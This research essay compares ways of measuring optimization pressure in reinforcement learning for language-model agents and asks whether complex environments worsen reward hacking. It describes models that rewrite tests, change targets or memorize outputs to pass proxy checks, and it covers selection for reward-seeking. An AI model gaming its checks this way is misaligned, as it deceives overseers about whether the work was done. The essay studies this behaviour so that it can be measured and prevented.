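Initial success rates near zero are hard to estimate, and this uncertainty affects the two-outcome KL and the log-odds gain much more than the raw gain. Suppose a trained policy passes 60% of the time and the initial rate lies somewhere between 0.01% and 2%. The raw gain is then between 58 and 60 percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes. The two-outcome KL could range from 1.68 to 4.85 nats, and the log-odds gain from 4.3 to 9.6.

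### Hacked successes in Countdown-Code

A more serious problem is that the proxy counts a hack as a success. If every correct solution passes, the proxy success rate equals the true success rate plus the hacking rate. When an agent discovers an exploit, the exploit raises its proxy success rate, so this measure of optimization pressure partly measures the hacking it should help to explain.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment in which both rates can be computed exactly. The model has to combine a few given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and returns both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the model's expression solves the original problem. The model can therefore hack the proxy reward by rewriting the test so that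 it always passes, or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

Only two of eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters learned to hack when the team trained them directly by reinforcement learning. The team then gave the other models supervised training before reinforcement learning, using about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. This data included every solution that passed the test, and 1.2% of these were hacks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B then also learned to hack during reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3% of attempts, always by attacking the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without supervised training, hacked in 60.7%, always by changing the target.

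Plotting true success against proxy success shows whether hacks replace failures or correct solutions. Policies that never hack lie on the diagonal, and a policy's vertical distance below it is its hacking rate. A policy moves right when its hacks replace failures, because it passes more often without solving more problems, and straight down when they replace correct solutions. Khalifa and colleagues saw signs of both. True success levelled off as hacking began in the two models that hacked without preparation, but it fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, so hacks must have displaced solutions those models could already find. The gain in proxy success does not measure that displacement, because a policy passes whether it hacks or solves the problem.

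The team also removed the hacked examples from the supervised data and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero, so proxy and true success both ended near 78%. The contaminated run ended with a proxy success of at least 96% and a true success of at most 4%. If both runs had started reinforcement learning at 30% proxy success, the two-outcome KL would be 0.49 nats for the clean run and 1.0 for the contaminated one. The contaminated run would appear to have had about twice as much optimization pressure, although the training recipe was identical.

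This makes the plot circular only at high proxy success. A proxy success of 60% is compatible with any true success from zero to 60%, so a fall in true success there is a real finding. But if honest policies can't exceed about 78%, every policy above that must be hacking, and the claim that hacking is universal at high pressure would be true by arithmetic alone. Comparisons are safest within the range that honest policies can reach.

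The success rate also depends on the sampling settings. The 96.3% came from always choosing the most probable token, and the rate was 85.0% with ordinary random sampling. The lower bound on KL holds only if the success rates and the KL come from the same setting.

Countdown-Code is a small test case with single replies and obvious hacks. Arithmetic can check its true reward, which is rarely possible for real agents. Measuring success on the training task can also miss changes in behavior on other tasks. On the HumanEval programming problems, a monitoring model flagged 3% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions as hacks before any of this training and 38% afterwards.

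### Comparing methods and task lengths

Researchers can calculate a gain in success for reinforcement learning, supervised training, best-of-n or a rewritten prompt. Like intrinsic performance, this measure gives equal values to methods that earn equal proxy reward, and the results of Gao and colleagues suggest that the methods' gold reward curves lie closer together when plotted against proxy reward than against KL. It also captures changes to the scaffold that a KL between two sets of weights would miss. But it counts a better search engine as pressure on the policy.

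The measure works across tasks of different lengths. A 200-token answer and a 20,000-token agent run that both improve from 2% to 60% get the same 1.68 nats, however much their wording has drifted. Unlike counts of episodes or attempts, KL and log-odds between success rates also account for difficulty, through the initial success rate. The measured success rate still depends on how long the agent is allowed to work. Normann and colleagues' final agent succeeded 78.3% of the time within five rounds and 93.3% within 20.

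The weakness of this measure is that it isn't independent of the outcome, because hacked successes count toward the gain. Calculating the gain from gold reward would be worse, because a policy ruined by overoptimization could get the same value as one that had barely begun training.

Few measures are easier to obtain than the gain in success rate or reward. Training software already records how often attempts pass, so the only extra work is measuring the initial policy on the same tasks. A thousand attempts are enough to estimate a success rate of 40% to within about 3 percentage points. The number of attempts needed becomes a problem only when the initial policy almost never succeeds, which is common on the long, difficult tasks where a replacement for KL would be most useful.

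## Can pressure be measured as the strength of selection on behaviour?

We can use tools from population genetics to study which behaviours training favours, since a rise in the success rate shows only what training achieved. A policy can be treated as a population in which every possible attempt is an individual and its probability is its share of the population. Each training update changes these shares, and a behaviour spreads if the attempts that contain it get a higher average reward than attempts overall.

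The simplest version of this idea is the *replicator equation*:

rate of change of a behaviour's share = share × (its average reward − the average reward of all attempts)

*The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) derives the replicator equation from a model in which each individual picks another at random and copies its behaviour with a probability equal to its payoff. Suppose an agent uses a trick in 10% of its attempts, and passes 60% of the time with it but 40% overall. The trick's share then grows at a rate of 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points per unit of time. The learning rate determines how many updates make up a unit of time.

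### The Price equation

A more general tool is the *Price equation*, which George Price published in 1970 to track a trait's average across generations. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply it to reinforcement learning. Give every attempt a trait score s, such as 1 if it edits the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the attempt's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average trait score after the update is the old policy's average of ω × s, and ω itself averages 1. The change in the average is therefore

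change in trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of ω × (change in s).

The first term is selection. The second is zero for any trait we can observe in the attempt, since an attempt that edits the tests does so regardless of which version of the model produced it. The second term matters for traits inside the network, because training can change how the network represents them.

The covariance is with ω, not reward. Reward affects ω because the training algorithm raises the probability of attempts that scored well. A trait that earns no reward can still spread if it tends to appear in those attempts, which Soubki and colleagues call *trait hitchhiking*. They compare it to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails.

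The paper's first experiment trains a table instead of a network. The table has 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, all equally likely at the start. Every action has a hidden quality that sets its chance of reward, and some actions carry a trait that is correlated with quality but has no effect on reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The Price equation reproduced the curves. This match was guaranteed, because the equation is an identity and all its terms can be computed exactly for a table.

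With a language model, the terms have to be estimated from samples, so agreement is no longer guaranteed. Soubki and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included a user's hint, and rewarded only correct answers. They then measured how often a wrong hint changed the model's answer. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint, while those whose training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time ignored wrong hints. The summed Price estimates ended within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. I hesitate to call this trait a hitchhiker, though.

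 Following a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so the reward favoured it directly.

The second experiment tracked 15 features inside a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 updates on grade-school mathematics. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into more interpretable parts. The team trained only later layers, so the features' scores for a given text could not change. Predicted and measured changes per update had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02. Features that were initially associated with correct answers generally became more active. They levelled off after three to five updates while accuracy kept improving, so selection on a trait can stop long before selection for reward does.

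The equation describes changes only after they happen, because ω is known only once the update is done. Forecasting them also requires a rule for how rewards determine ω, which SimHack's simulator estimates from earlier runs.

### One group of attempts

The table in the first experiment has such a rule. Each action has a log-weight, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that weight. An attempt's *advantage* under GRPO is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Advantages within a group average zero, so the update simplifies to

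gain in log-weight = learning constant × share of the group × mean advantage.

Suppose the coding agent makes eight attempts at a task. One repairs the code, one edits the tests and six fail. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Behaviour | Attempts | Reward | Advantage | Share × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.217 |
| Edited test | 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.217 |
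| Failure | 6 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.433 |

With a learning constant of 0.1, the log-weights of editing the tests and of an honest repair each rise by 0.022. In any pass-or-fail group, the passing rows add up to the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.433 for the two passing rows here.

Under the replicator equation, the standard deviation of reward within the group also determines how much an update raises the average reward. If the update multiplies each attempt's probability by 1 + 0.1 × its advantage, the average reward rises by 0.1 × the standard deviation. At a pass rate of 25%, the standard deviation is 0.433, so the pass rate rises to 29.3%. Heckel and colleagues' idealized model of GRPO has the same form.

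If all eight attempts fail, the spread is zero and nothing is selected. The same is true if all eight pass, even if seven of them edited the tests.

Real rewards often include extra terms that vary between attempts even when the task reward is the same for all of them. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model with a reward that included a length penalty. With such a reward, training can still select for shorter failures when every attempt in a group fails. Reflection filtered out tasks on which all or most attempts failed, which would limit this effect.

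### Adding selection up over a run

A natural axis is the sum of these standard deviations over all groups, multiplied by the learning constant. The two earlier runs each had 10,000 attempts in groups of eight, with success rates of 30% and 0.1%. If those rates stayed fixed, the standard deviations would add up to about 515 in the first run and 3.3 in the second. The runs use the same number of episodes and the same compute, but the selection differs by a factor of more than 150. The totals would be the same whether each attempt took 200 tokens or 20,000.

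No one seems to have plotted an overoptimization curve against selection strength yet. Soubki and colleagues plot their traits against training steps and don't compare proxy reward with gold reward.

The sum fails on Mao and colleagues' runs, as a sum of entropies does, because coin-flip rewards have the largest possible spread. Measuring the covariance between ω and reward on separate attempts fixes this, because a behaviour that was only lucky in training has no advantage there. But with a fixed grader and fixed tasks, those covariances add up exactly to the total gain in proxy reward, so the corrected axis is the same as that gain.

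Breeders often divide the gain in each generation by the trait's standard deviation. If we do the same for reward, the total depends on the steps taken as well as the final success rate. Best-of-100 raises a success rate of 1% to 63% in a single step, a gain of 6.3 standard deviations. Training that reaches 63% in many small steps gains a total of only 1.6, because the standard deviation grows as successes become more common. This scale would therefore not make search and training comparable, even when they end at the same success rate.

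### Common behaviours and varied tasks

The replicator equation and the table's rule make different predictions for rare behaviours. Two behaviours with the same reward grow at the same relative rate under the replicator equation, but under the table's rule the more common one grows faster, because each behaviour's log-weight gain is proportional to its share. Suppose the coding agent starts with honest repairs in 2% of attempts and edited tests in 1%, and both earn the same reward. By the time honest repairs reach 20%, edited tests would be at 10% under the replicator equation, but still below 2% under the table's rule. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, explores rich-get-richer dynamics of this kind, in which training amplifies a starting habit even where the reward doesn't depend on it.

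Starting shares also matter in the debate about *reward-seeking*, a pattern in which the model chooses whatever it believes will score well. Redwood Research treats such patterns as competitors under selection in its behavioral selection model. *Physics of RL* builds a toy model on that idea and finds that more varied training can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. On a log-log plot, the boundary between runs where reward-seeking wins and runs where it loses is roughly a straight line.

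A rough calculation with the table's rule gives a similar dividing line. Suppose each of D environments rewards its own habit, which starts at a 1% share, while reward-seeking works equally well in all of them. Each habit gains in only one update out of D, when its own environment comes up, but reward-seeking gains in every update. Under this rule, the number of useful updates a behaviour needs to take over is roughly inversely proportional to its starting share. Reward-seeking therefore takes over first if it starts above 1%/D, which is 0.1% with ten environments and 0.01% with a hundred. The calculation assumes that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over fully to the others, and variety helps it less if it doesn't.

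*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, studies the broader question of why some traits become more common during training. The team developed a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition to measure the training pressures behind these changes, and tested it on several training pipelines. They aim to find what makes misaligned traits more common so that developers can address the cause.

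Evidence of reward-seeking in large models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 grew more sensitive to the grader's preferences during training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect with checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. The two training runs differ in too many ways to say whether variety of training explains the different results.

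Variety in training environments makes total selection awkward to use as the horizontal axis, whether or not that variety favours reward-seeking. A run on one environment and a run on a hundred can have the same total selection but favour quite different behaviours, so researchers would have to add up selection separately for each behaviour they care about.

### New behaviours and spillover

Selection works only on behaviour that occurs. In the table, a trait that no action carries can't spread, however well it would have correlated with reward. A language model gives almost every behaviour some probability, but a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt has about a 95% chance of never appearing in 51,200 attempts, the size of a *Steering RL Training* run. Sampling settings can also exclude a behaviour entirely. Reflection's training software ignored the least likely tokens, which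 together made up at most 1% of the probability at each step, so a behaviour that had to begin with one of them could not be sampled at that step. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out more generally that exploration determines which behaviours the reward function can evaluate. If pressure is measured as selection, a run could therefore stay near zero for thousands of attempts and begin to rise only after one lucky discovery.

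Behaviour can also change on tasks where there has been no selection. Beam's training contained no search or browsing tasks during the first 83% of the run, yet its score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between the 27% and 83% marks. A sum over search tasks would have been zero throughout that period. The Price equation can still account for such a change if someone computes ω on search tasks, because ω includes the effect of every update, whichever task it came from. Predicting the change is harder because it depends on how strongly learning from one trajectory changes the probability of another. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on models that collapse onto one strategy, includes a factor for this effect in its equation, even between trajectories from different prompts, but nobody knows these factors in advance for a large network.

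The learning constant has a similar problem because, although it is an explicit setting in the table, in a network it also depends on the optimizer, the batch size and how the model represents the behaviour. A team could fit it to one recipe by comparing predicted and measured gains in reward, but would need to refit it for a second recipe. If the team fits it separately to every run so that the two gains match, the axis again measures only the gain in reward.

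### What selection can add

Selection is most useful when researchers measure it separately for each behaviour. Reflection had a judge model review attempts that passed the tests, and gave those flagged as hacks the same reward as failures of equal length. The team updated the judge's instructions as the model discovered new hacks, so a new hack would have had a positive advantage at first and a negative one after the update. Separate sums for honest repairs and for hacks would show that reversal, whereas KL, compute and episode count would keep rising.

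Measuring selection for hacks separately makes the measure less independent of the outcome. Total selection uses only the proxy reward, so a later fall in gold reward would be a real finding, though the reservation about hacked successes applies here as it does to the success rate. The sum for hacks alone partly measures the outcome, so plotting the hacking rate against it would be nearly circular. That sum belongs on the vertical axis or in an explanation of the curve.

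Group rewards are already in the training logs, so the uncorrected sum takes almost no extra work to compute. The Price version requires the probability of each sampled attempt under two checkpoints, which makes it depend on attempt length again. Reflection reports a median divergence of 0.00022 nats per token between the policy that generated an attempt and the one being trained, which were on average five updates apart. Over 20,000 tokens, that adds up to 4.4 nats. If the log-ratios are roughly normal, ω then varies so much that 6,600 sampled attempts carry about as much information as one. Comparing consecutive checkpoints would greatly reduce this variation, but a long run would need thousands of comparisons, and their errors would also add up.

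## Does the choice of measure change the verdict on whether complex environments are riskier?

The choice of measure can change the verdict, as an invented example with two tasks shows. Suppose a team trains the same initial policy on both tasks and records where gold reward peaks. Task A takes 500 tokens per episode. Its gold reward peaks after 20,000 episodes, when the success rate has risen from 30% to 60% and the policy has drifted by 0.01 nats per token. Task B is a long agent task that takes 20,000 tokens per episode. Its gold reward peaks after 10,000 episodes, when the success rate has risen from 2% to 40% and the policy has drifted by 0.002 nats per token.

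A task overoptimizes sooner on a given axis if its gold reward peaks at a lower value on that axis.

| Measure | Task A at its peak | Task B at its peak | Overoptimizes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 20,000 | 10,000 | B |
| Per-token KL (nats) | 0.01 | 0.002 | B |
| Total selection | about 1,100 | about 400 | B |
| Trajectory KL (nats) | 5 | 40 | A |
| Tokens generated | 10 million | 200 million | A |
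| Gain in success rate (points) | 30 | 38 | A |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.25 | 3.49 | A |
| Two-outcome KL (nats) | 0.19 | 0.90 | A |
| Matching number of attempts | 2.6 | 25 | A |

Total selection here is the sum of the reward's standard deviations within groups of eight attempts, if the success rates rise steadily.

Episode length causes much of the disagreement between the measures. B's episodes are 40 times as long as A's, so B uses 20 times as many tokens even though it runs half as many episodes. B drifts a fifth as much per token as A, but because its episodes are 40 times as long, its trajectory KL is eight times as large. If B's episodes had only 2,000 tokens and nothing else changed, its trajectory KL at the peak would be 4 nats. B would then overoptimize sooner than A as measured by trajectory KL, but still later as measured by tokens generated.

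The measures of success depend on where each task starts. B starts at 2%, so its gain is large on every scale. If it had started at 15%, its gain would be 25 points and its two-outcome KL 0.18 nats, so B would overoptimize sooner than A on both measures. But its gain in log-odds would be 1.33, so A would still overoptimize sooner on that scale. Total selection gives the opposite verdict from the success gain because B has half as many groups, and at a 2% success rate 85% of groups contain no success to select.

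These differences matter if the team uses task A to decide when to stop training on task B, where gold reward peaks at 10,000 episodes. Suppose KL grows with the square of the number of steps, as Gao and colleagues saw without a KL penalty. If the team stops B at the token count where A's gold reward peaked, training ends after 500 episodes. Training ends after about 3,500 episodes if the team matches trajectory KL instead, after 20,000 if it matches episode count, and after about 22,400 if it matches per-token KL.

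### Equal in what respect?

The claim is that the same optimization pressure does more harm in a more complex environment. Tasks A and B can support either this claim or its opposite, depending on how "the same" is defined.

One way to avoid the problem is to compare only fully optimized agents. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) derives a strong version of the claim from five axioms, one of which is that optimization is effective. As designers add tools, the number of aspects of quality that matter grows combinatorially, while spending on evaluation grows at most linearly with the number of tools. The share of quality that the evaluation covers therefore falls towards zero, and the severity of hacking grows without bound. Because this result only describes the end point of optimization, a developer can't use it to determine whether 10,000 episodes are safer in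 one environment than in another.

Experiments differ in what they hold equal when they stop. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, but the tests that combined those features were hidden. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests at every task size, so proxy scores were roughly equal across tasks. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew with task size, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code.

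Large programs presumably took many more tokens to write, so the tasks weren't equal in compute. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), and most of the failures were features that didn't work together, which may just mean that large programs are harder to finish. But one case was clearly overoptimization. While searching for a C compiler, an agent produced a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search then selected a 2,900-line lookup table of memorized outputs instead, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

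Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested each of 13 finished models on standard and hard versions of the same tasks, with the same exploits available in both. The median honest solution took 12 tool calls in the standard version and 23 in the hard one. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the hard version; DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. Each model had the same weights in both versions, and therefore the same training episodes and compute, but its trajectory KL from the initial policy may have differed because the attempts differed in length. This is good evidence that harder honest work makes a given model more likely to use exploits, but it doesn't show where gold reward would peak if someone trained on these tasks.

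### How much information does a safe proxy need?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a theory of why very capable agents can do badly in complex environments. In its model, a designer has a true reward for every possible outcome but gives the agent only a proxy. The agent knows how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, and it chooses the policy with the highest average proxy reward. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning that they depend only on the outcome.

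They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is a policy chosen in complete ignorance, such as an untrained network controlling a robot, which achieves little and does little damage. The best average true reward of such a policy is V₀. The second is a highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary reward function. This agent is much more dangerous because it may rearrange the world for a goal unrelated to what the designer wants. The best average true reward from such an agent is V̄, which they assume is close to zero, and its standard deviation is σ̄. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† that lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

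Their first theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

information in the proxy ≥ (two-outcome KL between V† and V̄ + σ̄/2) / attainability

Attainability is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where this average is highest. The KL term reflects the information needed to identify one safe outcome. That outcome may be impossible, so the designer needs a list of alternatives, and the agent must try about 1/attainability of them to find one it can reach.

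Suppose V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001. The two-outcome KL is then 2.76 nats, or about 4 bits. If every outcome is attainable, the proxy needs at least 4 bits. If even the most attainable outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. Complexity affects the formula through this chance, because an agent is less likely to be able to produce one exact sequence of events in an environment where many things can happen.

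The theorem assumes that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. This is its easiest assumption to challenge, because real reward models generalize. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to known categories of outcomes, where every outcome in a category has the same reward. The bound then depends on the attainability of the best category. They argue that this could be as low as the attainability of a single outcome, but their argument assumes that all outcomes in a category are attainable in exactly the same environments. If "the program works and nobody tampered with the tests" is one category, and a capable agent can nearly always reach it somehow, the bound falls back to a few bits.

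The theorem puts no limit on optimization. A second result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, adds one. The agent now chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximize

λ × average proxy reward − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where P₀ is uniform over the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. They interpret λ as optimization pressure. However little information the proxy may contain, there is some proxy within that budget and some positive λ that together beat V₀, provided that some of the policies in P₀ can turn out better than others. Too much pressure is catastrophic and the right amount is useful, much as in the overoptimization curve.

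This limit resembles a KL penalty in language-model training, but it compares distributions over whole policies, so it doesn't grow just because attempts get longer. The pressure λ is a multiplier on reward rather than a distance. If each policy either always passes or always fails, λ sets the gain in the log-odds of passing, as it does with an ordinary KL penalty. If we read pressure as this gain, task A peaks at 1.25 and task B at 3.49, so the more complex task withstands more pressure.

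Goldilocks' Law doesn't specify where the best λ lies, or how it changes as outcomes become less attainable. The theory therefore supports the claim that complex environments are riskier when pressure is unlimited, but doesn't settle it at moderate pressure. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty and early stopping both limit how much the agent learns about its environment. The amount learned could be another measure of pressure, but it would be hard to quantify for an agent that learns about its environment through its tools during every attempt.

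### An experiment to compare the axes

A direct test would train the same initial model in environments that differ in horizon and tool use but share the same reward flaw. It would vary the number of turns and the number of tools separately to separate their effects. The proxy reward would be a pass-or-fail check with one planted flaw. The gold reward would be an exact check not used in training, as in Countdown-Code.

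*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) provides most of the tools needed to plant the flaw. It wraps text games in a simulated file system that contains an answer file or the game's buggy source code, and fixed rules flag any attempt that uses either one. A designer can set the difficulty of the game and the difficulty of reaching the answer separately, for example by adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi without moving the answer file, or by hiding the file more deeply or encrypting it without changing the puzzle. The paper tests five already trained models on three games, and most of them hacked more often as the game got harder. It leaves training in these environments to future work.

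Most of the candidate measures rise together within a single run, so the team can't tell from one run which of them matters. It would need to train with several recipes in each environment, varying the learning rate, group size and KL penalty, and also run best-of-n searches from the initial policy. It would log trajectory and per-token KL, episodes, tokens, compute, success rates and total selection on the same checkpoints.

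The simplest analysis is to plot gold reward against each measure and check which measure makes the curves from different environments coincide. All environments need to share the same scale, because rescaling the axis separately for each one would line up the peaks under any measure. The distance between peaks is also not enough to compare measures. The peaks of tasks A and B differ by a factor of 8 in trajectory KL but only 2.8 in its square root, although both contain the same information.

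Predicting the peak in an unseen environment avoids this problem. For each measure, the team would find the median value at which gold reward peaked in the other environments, stop training in the new environment at that value, and record how much lower gold reward was than at the best checkpoint. With an odd number of peaks, taking the square root or logarithm of a measure doesn't change where this rule stops training. Some measures may never reach the stopping value, because a success rate can't pass 100%. In those cases, the team should count the loss from training to the end.

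Deng and colleagues also tested their simulator on unseen recipes. They scored its predictions of the median onset and of the 20th percentile, which is more useful to a cautious developer. But all their recipes drew on the same pool of programming problems, so predicting a peak in a new environment would be a harder test.

Hacking complicates the comparison by changing the length of attempts. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of very long software tasks, reports that attempted exploits used between 0.05 and 0.45 times as many tokens as honest work on the same task. If half of the attempts in task B became hacks a quarter as long, the average attempt would shrink from 20,000 tokens to 12,500. At an unchanged 0.002 nats per token, trajectory KL would fall from 40 nats to 25 as hacking spread, and the curve would turn back toward lower KL. The team should therefore record length separately for honest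 and hacked attempts.

### A possible source of matched tasks

The environments also need to have the same objectives, so that differences in the curves don't simply come from different tasks. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (Jing, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make tasks longer while keeping the objective, underlying facts and scoring fixed. A language model proposes changes to how the agent gets information and what it must do first. Automatic checks confirm that the agent can still recover everything it needs, and each accepted version becomes the starting point for the next, for up to ten rounds.

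In one task, the agent has to reconcile customer, bank and invoice records. The original version lets it read three files directly. Later versions make it look up links, prepare exports and rebuild an index before it can see the same records. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made three tool calls in the original and 171 in the final version, where it ran out of turns before writing its report.

Over 105 such workflow tasks, the agent averaged 3.55 turns and 8 tool calls on the originals, and 43 turns and 206 tool calls across all the versions up to the tenth round. The horizon grew much longer while the objectives stayed the same. But Jing and colleagues trained models only to imitate recorded attempts, so nobody yet knows how reinforcement learning would go in the longest versions. The method also adds only one kind of complexity, a longer path to the same information, so its results might not carry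 over to the large programs in *SpecBench*, where the difficulty is making many parts work together.

The tasks would also need a planted flaw, because three researchers reviewed the original and final versions of 60 tasks and found no way to bypass the scoring. The flaw would have to stay the same number of steps from the start in every version, which takes some care when each round changes the file paths.

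### What else could differ between the environments?

Which outputs a proxy overrates can change how true reward responds to optimization, even with the same initial policy and the same true rewards. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works out an exact example with five possible outputs. When the proxy overrates poor outputs that are rare at first, best-of-n raises true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68 before it falls towards 0.10 as n grows. When the proxy overrates a poor output that makes up half of the initial policy's outputs, true reward falls from the start. A new tool that makes a rare exploit easy to reach could also cause true reward to fall from the start.

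Whether to remove this difference depends on the question. More tools often bring more flaws, and *SWE-Marathon* lists exposed answer files, build scripts and writable compilers among the weak points of long tasks. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent in a complex environment wants to include that effect, but testing whether a long horizon is harmful in itself requires holding the flaw fixed. Wahi recommends keeping the environment and available actions fixed when comparing optimization methods, and reporting any change to them as part of the intervention.

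Long attempts also offer more chances to hack. Thaman joined tasks into chains and found that exploit rates generally rose with the length of the chain. An agent with a constant 2% chance of hacking at each step would hack in 2% of one-step chains and 13% of seven-step chains. The observed rates also jumped at the fifth step, the first that the agent can't check for itself. Length and hidden checks therefore changed together, and their effects are hard to separate with only five chains of each length per model.

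Initial success rates are the hardest thing to match. In Jing and colleagues' final environments, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded on 5.71% of tasks, compared with 82.86% originally. Most groups of eight attempts at the final versions would contain no success, so training might barely begin. A team could stop after one round, when success was still 60%, and compare those tasks with shorter ones that have the same initial success rate, but the objectives would then differ. Training the model on solved examples first would raise the rate, but the runs would no longer start from the same policy. The most practical approach is probably to use several combinations of length and initial success rate and estimate the two effects together.

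Aouad and colleagues showed that the best KL budget depends on how much data the proxy was trained on. Proxies trained on human comparisons therefore add another variable, which a programmed check with a planted flaw avoids.

Variation between seeds determines how many runs, and so how much compute, the experiment needs. If the peaks are as noisy as hacking onset was in Deng and colleagues' runs, five seeds could reveal a twofold difference between environments but not a 20% difference. Those runs used about 9,000 GPU-hours in total, or 28 each, to train models with at most 4 billion parameters on single-reply tasks. Testing four environments and three recipes with ten seeds each would take 120 runs. If an attempt in the longest environment took 40 times as much compute as a single reply, the 30 runs there alone would need about 33,000 GPU-hours.

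### One axis or several?

Perhaps researchers should report several measures rather than choose one. Most of them can be logged together with little overhead, and the differences between them can be informative. In their study of multi-turn agents, Zhu and colleagues tracked two rewards during the same run on a coding task. Either one alone would have been misleading, because the reward for whole attempts, which training optimized, rose by 0.331 while a separate measure of the quality of individual steps fell by 0.097.

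Another of Wahi's examples gives a theoretical reason to doubt that one distance can determine the harm. All outputs in the example are worthless, but the proxy gives full reward to one of them. A policy 0.28 nats from the initial policy gets an average proxy reward of 0.15, while a policy only 0.013 nats away gets 0.40. But the first policy has moved away from the overrated output, and training on this proxy would not produce it. KL could still be a good guide among the policies that training reaches.

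If one environment's gold reward peaks earlier than another's in episodes, tokens, trajectory KL and success gain, the choice between those measures doesn't affect the verdict. When the measures disagree, the verdict depends on which one is used. Of tasks A and B, for example, one is riskier per episode and the other per token. A developer with a fixed budget of episodes or tokens needs only the verdict for that unit.

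Reporting several measures isn't enough for a stopping rule, which must also specify what to do when one measure has passed its limit and another hasn't. Having many measures also lets researchers choose the one that gives the verdict they expected. They can guard against this by naming the main measure before training starts and publishing the rest alongside it, with proxy and gold reward shown separately.
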